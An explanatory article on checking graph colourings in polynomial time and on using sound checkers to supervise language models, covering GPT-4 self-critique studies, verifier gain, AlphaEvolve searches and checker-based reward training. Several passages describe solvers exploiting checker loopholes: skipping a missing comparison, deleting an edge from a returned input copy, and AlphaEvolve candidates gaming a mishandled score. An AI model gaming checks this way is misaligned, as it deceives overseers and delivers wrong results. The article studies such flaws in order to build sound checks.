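# Checking a Graph Colouring in Polynomial Time, and Why Checkable Answers Make Language Models Easier to Supervise

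## Graph colouring and what it means to check an answer quickly

In discrete mathematics, graph colouring means assigning colours to the points of a network so that no two directly linked points get the same colour. Computer scientists use it as a textbook case of a problem whose answers are easy to check, although nobody knows a method that finds them quickly on every network. This difference has become useful to people who supervise language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People often cannot tell whether a model's answer is right by reading it, but they don't have to when a short program can check the answer.

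A *graph* consists of points, called *vertices*, and *edges*, each of which joins two vertices. A *proper colouring* gives every vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A graph is *k-colourable* if it has a proper colouring with at most k colours, and its *chromatic number* is the smallest such k. The corresponding *decision problem* is the yes-or-no question of whether a given graph is k-colourable for a given k.

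Exam timetabling is an everyday example of graph colouring. Each exam is a vertex, and an edge joins two exams if at least one student sits both. The colours are time slots, so a proper colouring with k colours is a timetable with k slots in which no student has two exams at once.

Suppose five exams, in algebra, biology, chemistry, drama and economics, clash in a ring: algebra with biology, biology with chemistry, chemistry with drama, drama with economics, and economics with algebra. The graph is a cycle of five vertices. Two slots are too few, because Monday and Tuesday would have to alternate around the ring, and economics would then clash with an exam on each day. With three slots, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign the exams, and 30 of these are proper.

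If we ignore the clash between economics and algebra, algebra can have any of three slots, and each later exam can have either of the two slots not used by the exam before it, which makes 3 × 2⁴ = 48 assignments. We then subtract the assignments that put economics and algebra in the same slot. Merging those two exams into one vertex turns the ring of five into a ring of four, so there are as many of these assignments as there are proper colourings of a ring of four. The same reasoning gives 3 × 2³ − 6 = 18 for that ring, where 6 is the number of proper colourings of a triangle. This leaves 48 − 18 = 30 proper colourings of the ring of five.

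Checking a single timetable needs none of this. One timetable assigns Monday, Tuesday, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, in the order of the list. Comparing the two days in each of the five clashing pairs shows that it works. If economics is moved to Monday, the fifth comparison fails.

### The checker and its running time

A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer (the research literature usually calls it a verifier). For colouring it fits in a few lines, if the colours have numbers from 1 to k:

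```
check(G, k, colour)
    for each vertex v of G
        if colour[v] is missing or is not one of 1, 2, ..., k
            reject
    for each edge {u, v} of G
        if colour[u] = colour[v]
            reject
    accept
```

The first loop checks that every vertex has a colour and that the colouring uses at most k colours. The second compares the colours at the two ends of every edge. With n vertices and m edges, the loops run n and m times, and each pass takes a small fixed amount of work. The whole check therefore takes on the order of n + m steps, which is roughly the time needed to read the graph.

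For a thousand exams there are at most 499,500 pairs to compare, which a laptop can do in a moment. The number of ways to assign those exams to three slots has 478 digits. Faster algorithms than trying them all can find the chromatic number of any graph with n vertices in about 2ⁿ × n steps, but for a thousand vertices that is still a number with over 300 digits.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, mainly distinguishes between these two kinds of growth. A program runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is bounded by a fixed power of the length of its input. Cook (2022), in the official description of the P versus NP problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, writes the bound for the worst input of length n as nᶜ + c, where c is a constant. The colouring checker stays well within this bound, but no choice of c makes the bound large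 enough for a search through 3ⁿ assignments.

### NP, and the difficulty of finding a colouring

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of those whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time, with the help of some extra evidence. Formally, a problem belongs to NP if there are a constant c and a polynomial-time checker V such that, for every input x,

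x is a yes-instance ⇔ there is a y with |y| ≤ |x|ᶜ for which V(x, y) accepts.

The bars denote length. For colouring, x is the graph together with the number k, y is a colouring, and V is the checker above. The name for y is a *certificate*: evidence that comes with an answer and lets someone else check it. The limit on its length matters, since a checker cannot even read an exponentially long certificate in polynomial time. Nothing in the definition requires a fast way of finding y. (The letters NP stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition by way of imaginary machines with several possible moves at each step.)

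To check an answer to a hard problem quickly, we need a certificate as well as the bare "yes" or "no". *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) explains that if a fast program could check bare answers, we could also solve the problem quickly by giving the program "yes" and then "no" and seeing which it accepts.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because V can ignore y and solve the problem itself. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. For every k ≥ 3, k-colourability is *NP-complete*, meaning it is in NP and a polynomial-time translation turns any other problem in NP into it. An algorithm that decided 3-colourability for all graphs in polynomial time would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, so no such algorithm exists if P ≠ NP.

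If either finding a colouring or deciding whether one exists can be done quickly, so can the other. A program that quickly finds a colouring whenever one exists can also be used to decide quickly whether there is one. Conversely, if a fast decision program returns "yes" for a graph, we can find a colouring by going through the pairs of vertices that no edge joins and adding the missing edge whenever the program would still return "yes". At the end, two vertices lack an edge only if they have to share a colour, so the groups of unjoined vertices are the colour classes. This procedure runs the decision program at most once per pair.

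All of this concerns the worst case. NP-completeness does not make any particular graph hard, and plenty of large timetables are easy.

P versus NP is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post of 3 December 2026 on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He lists 3-colouring a map as one of tens of thousands of equivalent problems. He believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

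He had given his reasons at more length in June, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). A proof would have to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including those that don't resemble a search. As an example, he makes up a test for cliques (groups of vertices that are all joined to one another) that uses only the gaps between certain numbers computed from the graph. The test doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it and infinitely many others like it. One reader objected that the classic proof about the halting problem also excludes infinitely many algorithms, and is short. Another replied that excluding all algorithms is easier than excluding only the fast ones. That seems right, because the known proof techniques of that kind provably cannot settle P versus NP.

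A related problem was solved in November, when the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The theorem is that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications suffices to compute the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. Fortnow explained on Computational Complexity why this does not settle P ≠ NP. Circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so a limit on the circuits does not carry over to programs.

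Whether P equals NP matters less to someone who wants to use a checker than it might appear. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, and that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still do fine on the problems people care about. A supervisor needs a colouring to be faster to check than to find for the graphs at hand. The colouring checker takes n + m steps whether or not P equals NP.

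### A colouring proves "yes"; a bad colouring does not prove "no"

The definition of NP is asymmetric. An accepted colouring proves that the graph is k-colourable, but a rejected one shows only that this colouring is wrong. For the ring of five exams, the checker rejects 213 assignments of three slots, and three slots would still be enough even if a solver submitted every one of them.

For two colours there is a remedy. A cycle with an odd number of vertices proves that a graph is not 2-colourable, since the colours would have to alternate around it and cannot. McConnell and colleagues describe a procedure that always ends with one certificate or the other. For a connected graph it runs as follows:

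1. Colour some vertex red.
2. Give its uncoloured neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, and record for each vertex which neighbour its colour came from.
3. Compare the two ends of every edge. If they always differ, output the colouring. If some edge has two ends of the same colour, follow the records back from both ends until the paths meet. The paths and the edge together form an odd cycle.

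If algebra is red in the exam ring, biology and economics must be green, so chemistry and drama must be red. But chemistry and drama are joined by an edge, so they can't share a colour. The path from chemistry back to algebra runs through biology, and the path from drama runs through economics. Together with the edge between chemistry and drama, these paths form an odd cycle, which here is the whole ring. To check such a certificate, a program confirms that the listed edges exist in the graph, form a cycle and are odd in number. The user has to understand why an odd cycle rules out two colours, but she does not have to know the theorem that every graph without a 2-colouring contains an odd cycle.

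With three or more colours, no kind of short certificate of "no" is known that works for every graph. Some graphs do have one. If four vertices are all joined to one another, they need four colours, so pointing them out proves that the graph is not 3-colourable. But a graph without four such vertices may still not be 3-colourable, since even graphs with no triangles can have an arbitrarily high chromatic number.

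Nobody knows of a type of short certificate that can prove, for every graph that is not 3-colourable, that no 3-colouring exists, and most complexity theorists would be surprised if there were one. The class *co-NP* contains the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short certificates checkable in polynomial time. Such certificates would put 3-colourability in co-NP. Because 3-colourability is NP-complete, NP and co-NP would then be the same class, which few researchers believe. Long certificates exist, such as a complete record of a failed search, but their length may grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

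### Sound checkers and untrusted solvers

A checker is *sound* if it has no *false positives*, meaning wrong answers that it accepts, and *complete* if it has no *false negatives*, meaning right answers that it rejects. The colouring checker is both sound and complete for deciding whether a given assignment is a proper colouring of a given graph with at most k colours.

A small mistake can make a checker unsound or incomplete. If the checker skips the comparison between economics and algebra, it accepts 48 assignments for the exam ring, of which 18 are wrong, so it is still complete but no longer sound. A checker that accepts "Monday" but rejects "Mon." is sound but incomplete, and a program that rejects everything is sound but useless.

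False positives do more harm than false negatives. A solver can try again after a false negative, perhaps with the day spelled out, but a false positive leaves some students with two exams on Monday morning. The difference matters more when the solver makes repeated attempts. A solver that submits random assignments until one passes the four-comparison checker will deliver a wrong timetable in 18 cases out of 48, and one that has found the missing comparison and has some reason to exploit it can deliver a wrong timetable every time.

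Soundness is what makes a checker valuable to someone who does not trust the solver. Written out for colouring, it is the following statement:

If the checker accepts an assignment y for a graph G, then y is a proper colouring of G with at most k colours.

Soundness must hold for every assignment, whether the solver was brilliant, careless or trying to fool the checker. So if the checker is sound and tests the property the user wants, an accepted answer is right whoever produced it. A registrar who can't colour a graph can accept a timetable from a system far better at it than any human.

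A sound check lets us trust an answer without assuming that the solver will behave as it did before. We need that assumption when we trust an expert or a program because it has been right in the past. The assumption is risky for a language model whose workings nobody fully understands, and riskier for one that might behave differently when it matters.

The conclusion is narrow, though. Most obviously, the specification may be incomplete, so a timetable without clashes can still put 300 students in a room for 80. The exam ring has 30 proper colourings with three slots, and the solver chooses which one the school gets. The check also covers only the answer. It does not limit what a solver with access to other systems does while working, and it cannot force a solver to produce an answer it would rather withhold.

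If the solver returns the graph along with the colouring, and the checker reads that copy, the solver can pass by deleting an edge whose endpoints share a colour. McConnell and colleagues therefore have the checker keep a copy of the input that the solver cannot access, or monitor any changes to the input.

### Certifying algorithms

This reasoning predates language models. Programmers have long had to rely on software too complicated to verify, and McConnell and colleagues argued at book length that such software should provide proof that its answers are correct. They define a *certifying algorithm* as one that produces, with each output, a certificate that the output is correct. A simple checker then uses the input and the certificate to verify the output.

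The idea of an answer that can be checked quickly is very old. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and an extended version also returns two multipliers. For 21 and 15, the greatest common divisor is 3 and the multipliers are 3 and −4, because 3 × 21 − 4 × 15 = 3. Any number that divides both 21 and 15 must also divide 3 × 21 − 4 × 15, which is 3, so no common divisor can be larger than 3. Since 3 divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. Someone can check this with a few multiplications, without knowing Euclid's method.

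A bug turned this idea into a principle of software design. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began in 1989, included a program that tested whether a graph is *planar*, meaning that one can draw it on paper without crossing edges. The algorithm was well known and correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. They needed some days to find the mistake in the code. The drawing was in effect a certificate, and it exposed an error that their tests on a small number of graphs had missed.

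They rebuilt the program to give evidence for both answers. For a planar graph, it returns a description of a drawing, and the checker counts the vertices n, the edges m and the regions f and tests Euler's formula for a connected graph, n + f = m + 2. For a non-planar graph, it returns a piece of the graph that has one of two forbidden shapes. The planarity module has 900 lines of code and its checkers have 130. For another LEDA module, which pairs up as many vertices of a graph as possible, the figures are 280 and 26.

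Those ratios are a large part of the practical case for checking answers. Anyone who trusts an answer because the checker accepted it is relying entirely on the checker instead of the solver, which is a good trade only if the checker is easier to get right. A person can read twenty-six lines carefully, or even formally prove them correct. A certifying program is also tested every time it runs, whereas ordinary tests work only on inputs whose right answers somebody already knows.

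McConnell and colleagues were mostly worried about honest mistakes, but they saw that checking also protects against tampering. A user with a weak device can accept results from a fast remote server whose software she does not trust, because an output that passes the check is correct even if someone has tampered with the program. The same argument applies if a language model takes the place of the server.

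Mehlhorn and Näher also learned things about their own specifications by writing the checkers. One early LEDA program, which split a graph into well-connected parts, relied on the unstated assumption that every vertex has at least one edge. Writing a checker requires first stating the problem exactly, and for some tasks this is most of the work.

Producing a certificate can take longer than finding the answer alone. Testing whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices takes time proportional to its size, but in 2010 the fastest certifying method took time that grew with the square of the number of vertices. Some colleagues wanted to allow only certificates of polynomial length. McConnell et al. refused because only yes-or-no problems in both NP and co-NP could then have certifying algorithms, which would presumably exclude 3-colouring. They preferred to allow long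 certificates when a user can feasibly check them, and cited a round trip through 85,900 cities. A heuristic had found the route, and a long case-by-case computation of lower bounds then certified that no route was shorter.

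## GPT-4 colouring small graphs, with its own criticism and with an outside checker

A certifying program comes with a separate checker. In 2023 many researchers hoped that language models could do without one by criticising their own answers and improving them round by round. They could argue from complexity theory that if checking a colouring is much easier than finding one, a model that often colours graphs wrongly might still notice its mistakes.

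In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, on graph colouring. They generated 100 random planar graphs with 10 to 17 vertices and 24 edges on average, small enough for a person to colour by hand. For each graph, they gave GPT-4 the edges in plain sentences and the number of colours allowed, and asked for a colour for every vertex.

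If an answer was rejected, GPT-4 received a criticism and tried again, up to 15 times. In one version, the criticism came from GPT-4 itself, prompted separately with only the graph and the colouring. In the others, it came from a sound checker, a short loop over the edges like the one in the previous section. Depending on the version, the checker returned only "not correct", the first edge whose ends had the same colour, or all such edges. A run ended when the critic accepted a colouring or GPT-4 reached the retry limit, and the last answer was scored.

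GPT-4 solved 16 of the 100 graphs at the first try. With its own criticism it solved one. With feedback from the sound checker it solved nearly 40, and the level of detail in the feedback made no significant difference. The researchers then dropped the feedback, asked for 15 separate answers to the original prompt and used the checker to pick out any that was right. This solved 40, about as many as with the checker's feedback.

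### How self-criticism lost right answers

In 40 of the 100 runs with self-criticism, GPT-4 produced a proper colouring at some point but, as critic, never accepted it. In 39 of those runs, it objected to clashes that did not exist and moved on to a wrong answer. The other run counted as solved only because the proper colouring came in the last round. GPT-4 ended four runs by accepting an answer, and all four answers were wrong.

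In one transcript from the paper, GPT-4 was colouring a graph with 14 vertices and 17 edges. Its only mistake in the second answer was to give vertices 3 and 11, which share an edge, the same colour. Changing the colour of vertex 3 would have fixed it. The criticism omitted this clash and listed three others, between 2 and 3, 7 and 11, and 9 and 13, but none of those pairs shares an edge. GPT-4 then recoloured ten vertices and ended up with two real clashes.

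Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4's checking separately. They asked it to check 500 colourings of the same graphs: proper ones, proper ones with one vertex's colour changed to make them improper, ones with too many colours, random ones, and GPT-4's own earlier attempts. It accepted 2 of the 100 colourings built to be proper. It accepted 30 of the 500 overall, and 5 of those 30 were correct.

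Of the 500 colourings, 118 were right. GPT-4 accepted about 4% of the right ones and 7% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was right. Its verdicts were correct 72.4% of the time, while a program that rejected every colouring would have been correct 76.4% of the time.

The previous section argued that false negatives do less harm than false positives because a solver can try again. That holds if the solver can return to a correct answer after it has been rejected. In this loop, GPT-4 replaced each rejected answer with a new one, and after 15 rounds it had usually abandoned any correct colouring it had found.

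GPT-4 acted on criticism even when it was false. When the researchers told it that a correctly coloured edge was a clash, it changed the colours there 94% of the time, the same rate as when the clash was real. These local repairs often caused errors elsewhere, which probably explains why giving GPT-4 a full list of errors helped no more than telling it "not correct".

### Repeated tries and a yes-or-no checker

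A bare verdict gives the solver almost nothing to work with, so it may seem odd that it more than doubled the score. The reason is simple probability. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If at least one of several attempts is correct, a sound and complete checker is enough to get a right answer, because it accepts correct attempts and rejects wrong ones. For the ring of five exams with three slots, a random assignment is proper with probability p = 30/243, or about 12%. The chance that at least one is proper rises to about 86% with 15 random assignments and about 99% with 35.

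Without the checker, the extra tries would help little. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 answer each colouring prompt 15 times and submit its most common answer, so a correct answer counted only if it was also the most common. This solved 14 graphs, slightly fewer than a single try.

Repeated guessing helps little when p is close to zero. The 14-vertex graph in the transcript has 3,456 proper colourings with three colours, out of 4,782,969 assignments. A random guess is right about once in 1,400 tries, so 15 random guesses succeed with a probability of about 1%. For a timetable with a thousand exams, random guessing is hopeless. Since the checker only recognises solutions, the solver has to propose them often enough for one to turn up.

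GPT-4's scores suggest that its p was close to zero on many of the graphs. If p had been 16% on every graph, 15 tries would have solved about 93 of them and 25 tries about 99, but the 2024 paper reports 40 and 44. So p must have varied widely between graphs. If it were 40% on 40 of the graphs and zero on the other 60, a single try would solve 16 graphs and 15 tries would solve 40, matching the reported results. The real values were surely more varied, and the single tries used a setting with less randomness, but another dozen tries would have achieved very little on more than half of the graphs.

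The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. A model set to always give its most likely answer will give the same answer 15 times, so 15 tries are no better than one. Stechly and colleagues increased the randomness for this reason. Random tries can still share errors, though. If a model misreads the same sentence of the prompt every time, all its tries may fail in the same place.

### The Game of 24 and planning

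The 2024 paper repeated the experiment on three more tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its vocabulary disguised. The table gives the share of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved in each setting.

| Task | One try | Own criticism | Checker, right or wrong only | Checker, first error | 15 samples with checker | 25 samples with checker |
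|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

The sound checker beat self-criticism on every task, but Blocksworld differed from the general pattern in two ways. Self-criticism helped there, since GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans, compared with 96% of correct colourings. The content of the feedback also mattered a great deal. Naming the first faulty move raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the score from 25 blind samples.

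Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gains come from having enough guesses and a sound checker. This conclusion fits colouring better than planning. One likely reason is that a plan runs in order, so the moves before the first faulty one can be kept, whereas fixing a clash at one edge of a colouring can cause a clash at another.

Conflicts in a colouring can still be useful to a solver that keeps track of them. In *CORE* (2026), the checker returns the assignments that conflict, and a conventional search procedure decides what to try next. With this method, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 75.9% over five mathematics, puzzle and programming benchmarks, compared with 65.1% when it refined its answers over several rounds.

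Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before each verdict. In the Game of 24, this raised the share of correct verdicts from 87% to 99% and the score with self-criticism from 3% to 32%, but it took 17 times as much output. In colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of the right answers, and the loop solved none of the 100 graphs. GPT-4 could evaluate one short expression, but it could not go through some two dozen edges without inventing any.

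### Does ease of checking carry over to a model?

Both papers suggest, based on these failures, that language models work by "approximate retrieval", which means, roughly, reproducing patterns from their training text. If so, they argue, the complexity of a task should not matter to a model, and there is no reason to expect it to be better at checking answers than at finding them.

Complexity theory guarantees that a fast checking program exists, but not that a model will carry out that program when someone asks in English whether a colouring is correct. GPT-4 could write such a checker in Python, but it did not reach its own verdicts by following one.

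The claim that complexity is irrelevant has held up less well. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models solve problems from nine tasks and judge one another's answers. To compare the judges, they asked how much a solver gains if it keeps trying until a judge accepts. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a right answer and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Then

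P(an accepted answer is right) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Lu and colleagues subtract the solver's accuracy p from this and call the difference the *verifier gain*. For a sound judge, b is zero, so every accepted answer is right. With GPT-4's rates on colouring and p = 16%, only about 11% of accepted answers would be right, less than the 16% without a judge. More tries don't improve this figure, because they also produce more false positives.

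The gains were larger for Sudoku and logical formulas, which are hard to solve but easy to check, than for factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Gains were also good for school and competition mathematics. So the structure of a task affects how these models judge answers.

Matrix multiplication was one of the tasks with smaller gains. A matrix product can be checked quickly by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results, although Lu and colleagues write that no shortcut exists. The models' small gains suggest that they did not use this check, which supports the narrower point of the two GPT-4 papers that a fast check helps only if someone or something runs it.

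### Newer models as their own checkers

In experiments by Lu and colleagues, models still gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Judges were more likely to accept wrong answers from solvers whose answers resembled their own. Stronger solvers did not gain more from self-checking, possibly because they already check their work unprompted. The Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

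The typical error has also changed, from GPT-4 rejecting nearly every correct colouring to many later models accepting nearly everything. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad problems written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and then asked 29 models to grade the same steps. The weaker models marked almost every step as correct. GPT-5 did much better, with a *balanced accuracy* of 89.7% on whole solutions. This is the average of the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of wrong solutions it rejected.

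Pandit and colleagues also compared the three models' skill at solving the problems with their skill at grading their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps a model graded correctly was larger than the share it had solved correctly, and they take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a grader can match the solver's score without catching a single mistake. If it marks every step as correct, it agrees with the mathematicians on exactly the steps that are right.

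Written proofs are a harder test than colourings because no simple program can check them. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that the best judge they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 87.7%. Changing the wording of the prompt could lower GPT-5.2's score by as much as 27 points. Some judges repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, and others filled a gap in the proof themselves without reporting it.

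Although 87.7% accuracy is impressive for a judge, it is too low for a reliable filter. If the judge is as likely to accept a wrong proof as to reject a correct one, and the solver is right 16% of the time, the formula above implies that only 58% of accepted proofs would be correct. Naik and colleagues improved the smaller models by combining 12 judgements and accepting a proof only if at least eight were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, which is still well short of soundness.

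Models also have trouble correcting their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models correct an error when a user makes it but not when the same error appears in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate at 64.5% over fourteen open models and notes that adding "Wait" to the output reduced it by 89.3%, so the models evidently could correct themselves but did not. Training a model to produce better solutions doesn't seem to bring a corresponding improvement in self-checking, according to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), although training it to check itself does make it a better solver.

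*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested twelve models on 329 problems of 39 kinds, including k-colourability. Without tools, the models often stated correctly that a solution existed and then gave an invalid one. In 72% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning was right about whether a solution existed, but it solved only 18.5% of the problems. When it could write and run Python programs and use general-purpose solvers, it solved 70.5%. With the same tools, GPT-5.5 improved from 66.9% to 80.9% of problems solved.

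GPT-4's near-total failure as a checker is now only of historical interest, but the advice that Stechly and colleagues drew from it is still good. If a sound program can check the answer, a supervisor should run the program, even if the model's own opinion is usually right.

### Searching with an evaluator

In the experiments so far, the checker gives one verdict on each finished answer. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses automatic checks throughout a long search (Google DeepMind, 2025). A language model proposes changes to a program, and an evaluator runs the new program and scores the result. A database of scored programs supplies material for later prompts, so programs that score well become the starting point for further changes.

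A score can help where the repeated-sampling formula fails. Suppose a solution needs ten improvements, and each try has a one-in-ten chance of making the next one. The chance of making all ten in a single try is one in ten billion. If the evaluator gives each improvement a higher score and the search keeps it, the search needs about 100 tries on average. This works only if partial progress raises the score, and some problems have dead ends where partial progress doesn't raise it.

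Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, applied AlphaEvolve to Ramsey numbers, which are closely related to graph colouring. The Ramsey number R(3, 13) is the smallest n for which every graph with n vertices contains either three vertices that are all joined to one another or thirteen with no edge between any two. A graph with 60 vertices and neither of these patterns proves that R(3, 13) is at least 61. AlphaEvolve wrote search programs that improved the best known lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers, including R(3, 13), from 60 to 61, and R(4, 20), from 234 to 237.

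The graph is the certificate, so nobody has to trust the model or understand the search program. But checking it takes more computation than checking a colouring. A graph with 60 vertices has 34,220 groups of three vertices and about 5 trillion groups of thirteen. A program can rule out most of these without listing them, but for larger patterns the check becomes a hard search.

A long search can also expose flaws in the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that some candidate programs raised their score without solving anything, for instance by returning an unexpected data type that the scoring function mishandled. Because the search keeps whatever scores well, programs that exploit one such loophole can dominate later rounds.

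An earlier AlphaEvolve paper, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), shows one way to handle an evaluator that is slow and open to error. The researchers wanted small building blocks for proofs about MAX-4-CUT, the problem of giving a graph's vertices four colours so that as few edges as possible join vertices of the same colour. Checking one candidate of the final size meant testing at least on the order of 4¹⁹ conditions, about 275 billion. They had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checker, which made it about 10,000 times faster, and used the fast version during the search. For the building blocks used in the theorems, they went back to the brute-force checker and tested every condition.

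## Training a model on a checker's verdict: NP-Engine and RLVE

In the experiments with GPT-4, the checker picked out right answers without changing the model, but its verdicts can also be used to train the model. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, is training in which a program checks each answer and its verdict is the reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the name to a 2024 paper by Nathan Lambert and colleagues. It describes the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The average reward is then the probability that a single attempt succeeds, which is the p of the previous section. RLVR tries to raise p, which repeated sampling leaves unchanged.

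### One training step

A *rollout* is one sampled attempt by a model at a training problem. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method, one step on one problem goes as follows:

1. The model produces a group of G rollouts.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward r.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average of the group. The difference, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is the rollout's *advantage*: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
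4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the ring of five exams and two of the timetables are proper. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each proper timetable has an advantage of about +1.73 and each improper one about −0.58. If only one were proper, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a success gets more weight in training when it is rarer.

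The checker's verdict doesn't identify which part of a rollout made it succeed, so training reinforces every word in a successful rollout equally, including any pointless detours. The method relies on averaging over thousands of rollouts, because a habit such as rechecking each vertex's neighbours appears more often in successes than in failures, while pointless detours do not.

If all the rollouts in a group have the same reward, each one equals the average and every advantage is zero. This happens when all of them fail and also when all of them succeed. *POPE* (2026) points out that the update for such a problem is exactly zero, so a model can go on improving at problems it already solves sometimes while it learns nothing from the hard ones. With pass/fail rewards and independent rollouts, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

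P(mixed group) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

For groups of 16, this is almost 100% when p is 50%, about 15% when p is 1% or 99%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. Problems of medium difficulty are therefore the most useful in training, and a problem may stop being useful once the model has mastered it.

### The colouring task in NP-Engine

*NP-Engine* (Li, Fang et al., 2025) used RLVR to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ten NP-hard optimisation problems, including graph colouring, the travelling salesman problem and meeting scheduling. Each task has three programs. A generator makes new problems of adjustable size, a rule-based checker decides whether an answer is valid and measures how good it is, and a heuristic solver quickly finds a good but not necessarily optimal solution for comparison.

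In the colouring task, the model has to colour the graph properly with as few colours as it can, so the checker from the first section no longer enforces the limit k and counts the colours instead. Finding any valid colouring can be hard when k is fixed, but without a limit the model can always give each vertex its own colour, so all the difficulty lies in reducing the number of colours.

The program calculates the reward by adding a format score and a solution score. The format score is +1 if the answer is in the required format and −1 otherwise. The solution score is −1.5 if the solution is invalid. If the solution is valid, the score is a quality ratio, which for colouring is the number of colours the heuristic solver used divided by the number the model used.

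As an illustration, take a graph with 15 vertices that the heuristic solver colours with four colours. These are made-up numbers, but they fit the middle of the three training levels, which has 15 to 22 vertices and four to six colours. Correctly formatted answers would earn:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proper colouring with 4 colours | 1 + 4/4 = 2 |
| Proper colouring with 5 colours | 1 + 4/5 = 1.8 |
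| A separate colour for each of the 15 vertices | 1 + 4/15 ≈ 1.27 |
| Colouring with a clash | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The laziest valid answer, which uses 15 colours, scores 1.77 more than a colouring with a clash, while the heuristic's four-colour answer scores only 0.73 more than the lazy one. What the model learns also depends on the other rollouts in the group. If a group of four has two colourings with five colours, one with 15 and one with a clash, the average score is about 1.09. The lazy answer is above that average, so training makes it more probable. If a four-colour solution replaces the clash, the average rises to about 1.72, and the lazy answer is well below it. If all four rollouts used 15 colours, they would all score 1.27 and the model would learn nothing, even though a far better answer exists.

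Li and colleagues say the quality ratio is always above 0 and at most 1, which is true only if the model never beats the heuristic solver. If the solver used five colours on a graph that needs only four, a model that found a four-colouring would get a ratio of 5/4.

### More valid answers, but not much better ones

The test set has 100 problems per task, most of them larger than those in training. The colouring graphs have 32 to 40 vertices. Li and colleagues report the share of valid answers and the average quality ratio, counting invalid answers as zero. The last column of the table is the average ratio divided by the share of valid answers, which gives the average quality of the valid answers alone.

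| Tasks | Valid answers, before → after | Quality, before → after | Quality of valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph tasks, including colouring | 11.0% → 89.7% | 3.1 → 27.8 | 28 → 31 |
| Scheduling | 40.0% → 85.0% | 19.8 → 43.5 | 50 → 51 |
| Partitioning | 67.0% → 99.0% | 34.0 → 53.8 | 51 → 54 |
| Subset selection | 26.7% → 93.7% | 15.2 → 79.1 | 57 → 84 |
| Route planning | 3.5% → 98.2% | 1.0 → 28.9 | 29 → 29 |
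| Overall | 29.6% → 93.1% | 14.6 → 46.6 | 49 → 50 |

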